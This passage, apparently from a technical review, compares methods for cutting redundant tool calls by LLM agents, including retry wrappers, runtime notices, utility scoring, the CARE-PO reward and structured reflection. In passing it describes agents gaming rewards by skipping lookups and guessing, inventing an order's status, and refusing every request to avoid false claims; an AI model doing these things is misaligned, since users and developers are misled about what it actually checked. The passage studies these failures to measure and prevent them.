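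In a separate comparison on the activation task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80 percent of runs and duplicated an action in 20 percent. The full wrapper succeeded in 72 percent and duplicated an action in 28 percent, while plain retrying succeeded in 58 percent and duplicated an action in 42 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the check. Mansoor and colleagues don't report the total number of calls, which could rise even as duplicates fall, because each check is an extra read.

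The wrapper can also report that a successful call failed. As printed, the algorithm returns "failure" after its last retry without reading the response to that retry. The test allowed only one retry, so if a refund worked on that retry, the wrapper would still report a failure, although the actual code may differ. This could lead the agent to send the refund again, as false reports of failure did in the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues.

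### Notices during a run

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes ToolPulse, a program that adds a notice about the agent's behaviour to a tool's output when it detects one of several patterns, such as three identical calls in a row. Yang, Liu and Sun ran a coding agent with each of three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, once without notices and once with each of four kinds of notice, for 1,350 runs.

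The agent made identical calls three times in a row in only 34 of the 1,080 runs with notices. Those runs produced 164 notices. The agent stopped repeating the call after 80 of them, but in 60 of those cases it started another series of repeats later in the run. The other 20 notices, 12 percent of the total, had a lasting effect.

Even some of those 20 agents might have stopped without a notice, because the analysis compares the kinds of notice with one another and not with unassisted runs. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made two identical calls in a row on three occasions without notices and moved on each time. With notices, it moved on immediately in 58 to 89 percent of cases. The numbers are too small to show that notices did harm, but because of them Yang and colleagues decided to wait for a third identical call before intervening.

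A much more common pattern was a long stretch of similar steps, which ToolPulse detected in 570 runs. An LLM judge found 700 of the 1,841 notices about this pattern unjustified. Unnecessary notices can distract an agent. In one pilot task, the agent without notices installed a missing testing package, while the agent with notices first tried to write code that didn't need it.

The simplest notice only described the behaviour, and 67.8 percent of the justified notices of this kind led to a real correction. Adding fixed advice lowered this to 59.2 percent, and advice written by a second model gave 56.1 percent. Putting the notice and the tool's output into a JSON object gave 52.6 percent, but that group contained far more notices about identical calls, which rarely worked in any form. Without those notices, the gap between the simplest notice and the JSON version shrinks from about 15 points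 to 4.

The notices had little effect on whether the agent's fixes passed the tests. The fixes passed in 101 of 270 runs without notices and in 99 to 105 with them, depending on the kind of notice. Yang and colleagues measured the change in tokens instead of total calls, and most of their confidence intervals include zero.

### Scoring a call before making it

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, intervene before the call. At each step, a controller scores the possible actions, such as searching, answering or stopping, and chooses the highest score:

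score = expected gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

The language model estimates the gain and uncertainty itself, and the λ weights set how much each penalty matters. The redundancy penalty can apply only to exact repeats, or also to actions with a similar meaning. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on 200 HotpotQA questions:

| Average per question | Exact repeats | Similar meaning |
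| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer quality (F1) | 0.236 | 0.237 |
| Tokens | 1,294 | 1,157 |
| Tool calls | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Redundant tool calls | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Time | 1.138 | 1.346 |

Penalising similar actions used 10.6 percent fewer tokens at equal answer quality, but took 18 percent longer because of the time spent comparing the actions' meanings. It removed 0.16 calls per question, of which only 0.01 counted as redundant. If that count includes only exact repeats, the other removed calls may have been reworded searches. Otherwise, the penalty mostly removed calls that weren't redundant, without lowering average answer quality.

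An ordinary ReAct agent did better than either version, with an F1 of 0.266 and only 547 tokens. The controller's own prompts probably account for much of the difference, so the 10.6 percent reduction is relative to a method that uses more tokens than ReAct.

### CARE-PO's reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score simply rewards a low number of calls, the model may learn to make none. Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO's reward to cut the removable calls they had found without teaching the model to stop calling tools:

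R = [c + (1 − c) × b × Cov] × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = (S + D) / B + (1 − Cov)

The first bracket measures what the attempt achieved. In it, c is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cov is the share of a prepared list of evidence that appears in the tool results, and b, which is at most 0.30, sets how much credit a failed attempt gets for finding that evidence. The second bracket rewards using fewer calls, and γ sets how much each call lowers the score. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, this bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and a correct attempt always scores higher than a failed one.

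The penalty u compares S + D with a fixed budget B for the task, where S is the number of calls and D is the number that exactly repeat an earlier one. A repeated call therefore counts twice. Missing evidence also raises u. Finding only half of the evidence adds as much to u as using another half of the budget.

A judge model sets the budget B by reducing a successful recorded run to its essential steps and counting them, and a second prompt checks the result. B stays the same throughout training. OTC-PO, an earlier method, instead compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in the same group, so its standard becomes stricter as the model makes fewer calls.

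The next table applies the reward to a task with a budget of four calls, using γ = 2/3 and b = 0.30:

| Attempt | Cost u | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 2 calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all the evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 different calls, all the evidence | 2 | 0.71 |
| Correct, 8 calls including 3 repeats, all the evidence | 2.75 | 0.59 |
| Correct, no calls | 1 | 1.00 |
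| Wrong, 4 calls, half the evidence | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 0 |

Without the penalty for missing evidence, a correct answer with no calls would have a total penalty of 0 and receive a reward of 1.29, the highest in the table. With the penalty, it receives 1.00, so the agent gets a higher reward by finding the evidence in a few calls. But the reward doesn't require the agent to have a basis for its answer. A lucky guess still receives as much as a researched answer that used the whole budget, and more than one that went over it.

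Training compares each attempt with the others on the same task, so if all eight attempts make no calls and fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. CARE-PO therefore adds the successful recorded run to every group, which raises the average above the failed attempts' scores.

### Results at three model sizes

Each trained model has two settings, which the user selects with a tag in the prompt. A call costs more under the "low" setting than under "high" during training, so the model learns to make fewer calls when it sees the "low" tag. These are the results on GAIA, averaged over three runs:

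| Model size | Untrained, success | Untrained, calls | Low, success | Low, calls | High, success | High, calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 27.5% | 8.27 | 31.9% | 5.01 | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 40.2% | 8.26 | 39.8% | 3.42 | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 51.3% | 10.66 | 57.4% | 5.20 | 54.7% | 6.12 |

The models made fewer calls under every setting, and accuracy rose in every case except the 9-billion-parameter model under the "low" setting, where the small drop could easily be chance. More than half of that model's saving in calls came from runs that had got stuck at the 20-call limit before training. OTC-PO's 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 calls per attempt during training, while CARE-PO's models kept using their tools.

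The 9-billion model did worse on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two steps and so leave few calls to cut. On 2Wiki, one of these sets, its success rate fell from 75.8 percent to 63.2 percent under "low" and to 70.4 percent under "high". On Bamboogle, another, it averaged 0.50 calls under "low", so it answered at least half of the questions without calling a tool. Ye and colleagues' combined score for success and economy implies that it got about 43 percent right, compared with at least 60 percent for the untrained model. The 4- and 27-billion models had no significant losses on these sets.

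Of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model stopped making under "low" in the GAIA runs, the judge classed 58 percent as repeats and 20 percent as adding nothing, but 21 percent as necessary. The average success rate did not show this loss, perhaps because avoiding endless repetition let enough other runs succeed.

A simpler penalty can also work. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's tool turns fell from 6.83 to 2.77, and its accuracy was about the same as with a reward for correctness alone. The study used different tasks, so it doesn't show which reward is better.

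### Training an agent to repair a failed call

CARE-PO penalizes repeated calls, whereas Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, train models to write a short diagnosis of why a call failed and then a corrected call. For example, if get_order("44l7") fails because the order number contains the letter "l", the model should identify the letter and call get_order(4417) instead of repeating the failed call.

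Su and colleagues made about 5,000 training examples by breaking correct calls: they changed the order, repeated calls, chose the wrong tool or corrupted the arguments. A language model simulated the error messages, and people edited the diagnoses. The reward compares the model's diagnosis with the edited one and requires its calls to match the reference exactly, ignoring order. It also penalises a wrong number of calls by |n − m| / max(n, m), where n is the number in the reference and m is the number the model made. If the model makes four calls and the reference has one, the penalty is 0.75 before weighting.

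| Model | Multi-turn accuracy, before | Multi-turn accuracy, after | Repaired at first try, before | Repaired at first try, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% | 14.9% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 20.8% | 9.6% | 14.9% |

The accuracy figures come from a public benchmark of tool-calling conversations, and the repair figures come from the researchers' own test of broken calls. All three models improved but still failed most of the tasks. Su and colleagues write that the method also reduces redundant calls, but their main results don't include call counts.

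### Calls and groundedness together

Most of these methods would miss an agent that looks up order 4417 once, receives "packed" and tells the customer that it has shipped:

| Method | What it examines | Would it catch "shipped"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache | whether it has a stored result for the call | no |
| Check before retrying | whether an action took effect | no |
| Notices, redundancy penalty | patterns or similarity in the agent's actions | no |
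| CARE-PO | evidence in tool results, and the final answer in training | only if it makes the graded answer wrong |
| Structured reflection | the diagnosis of a failed call, in training | no, because the lookup succeeded |

Structured reflection comes closest to checking a report, since a diagnosis is the agent's account of an error. But it scores the diagnosis by its similarity to a reference, so a diagnosis that names the wrong order could still score well. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) connects calls and reports more directly. It gives each tool output an identifier and has the agent cite the outputs it relies on. It then alters some of the cited evidence to test whether the agent used it, and rewards final answers that are consistent with that evidence. The status line tested by Sethi and colleagues also improves reports directly, while Concord corrects the text that reports are based on.

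Developers should report a groundedness score beside the call count, because an agent can also make fewer calls by guessing. Suppose two updates each reduce the support agent's average from three calls to two. After the first, the agent no longer looks up the same order twice, and 95 percent of its claims about orders remain grounded. After the second, it skips some first lookups and guesses the status, and the share of grounded claims falls to 75 percent. Only the first update is an improvement, but developers couldn't tell that from the call count alone.

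The groundedness score has to include runs without any tool calls, because an agent is most likely to invent results in those runs. The developer should count refusals separately, since an agent that refuses every request makes no false claims and few calls. With a cache, the developer also needs to count the agent's calls separately from those that reach the tool. The developer also needs to compare a sample of cached results with fresh ones, since a groundedness check would pass a claim based on an outdated result.
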